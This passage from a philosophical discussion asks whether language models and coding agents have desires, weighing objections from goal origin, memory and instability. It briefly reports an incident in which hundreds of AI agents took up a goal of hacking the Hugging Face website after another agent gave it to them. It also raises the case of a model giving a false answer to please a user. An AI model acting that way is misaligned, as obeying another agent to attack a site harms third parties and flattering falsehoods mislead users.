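The argument does not work for theories that require conscious feelings. On a pleasure-based theory, for example, a system that can't feel pleasure has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that people could have moral desires that move them to act out of duty without any pleasure, and that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. The first reply will not persuade someone who thinks that duty can move people without desire, as Gosling's visit to his depressed acquaintance seems to suggest. The second shows that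 we are willing to attribute desires from behaviour, though perhaps only because we would assume that the aliens had feelings too.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are less sure that language models have the right dispositions. They do not think it matters that many models can only produce text, since a person who could act only by writing might still have desires. Some models can control robots. Coding agents break a large task into parts, write and test programs, and try again when something fails. It is natural to describe a coding agent as wanting to complete the task.

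They see three complications, however. A user usually gives the agent its goal. Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. And an agent's behaviour depends on its training, its developer's instructions and the user's requests, and these may not produce a single set of goals.

The behavioural definition does not consider where a desire came from, so the first complication is not a problem for it. If Nora fetches tea because Omar asked her to, she can still want to get it. An artificial agent's goals also don't always come from people. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent gave it to them. Lack of memory is not a problem for the one-choice version either, though it means a desire may last only as long as the session.

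Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious objection. Slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a language model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it differently in different conversations.

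The second reply needs more detail before anyone can test it. Almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody, so a defender has to say what a model with this goal would do when, for example, the user would be happier with a false answer. The first reply is easier to combine with the behavioural definition, which can be applied separately to the model's beliefs, options and choices in each conversation. But if the first reply is right, a model's behaviour in one conversation may be poor evidence of what it will want in the next. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and suggest testing whether a model that plays a strategic game keeps to a coherent plan when researchers vary the prompt.
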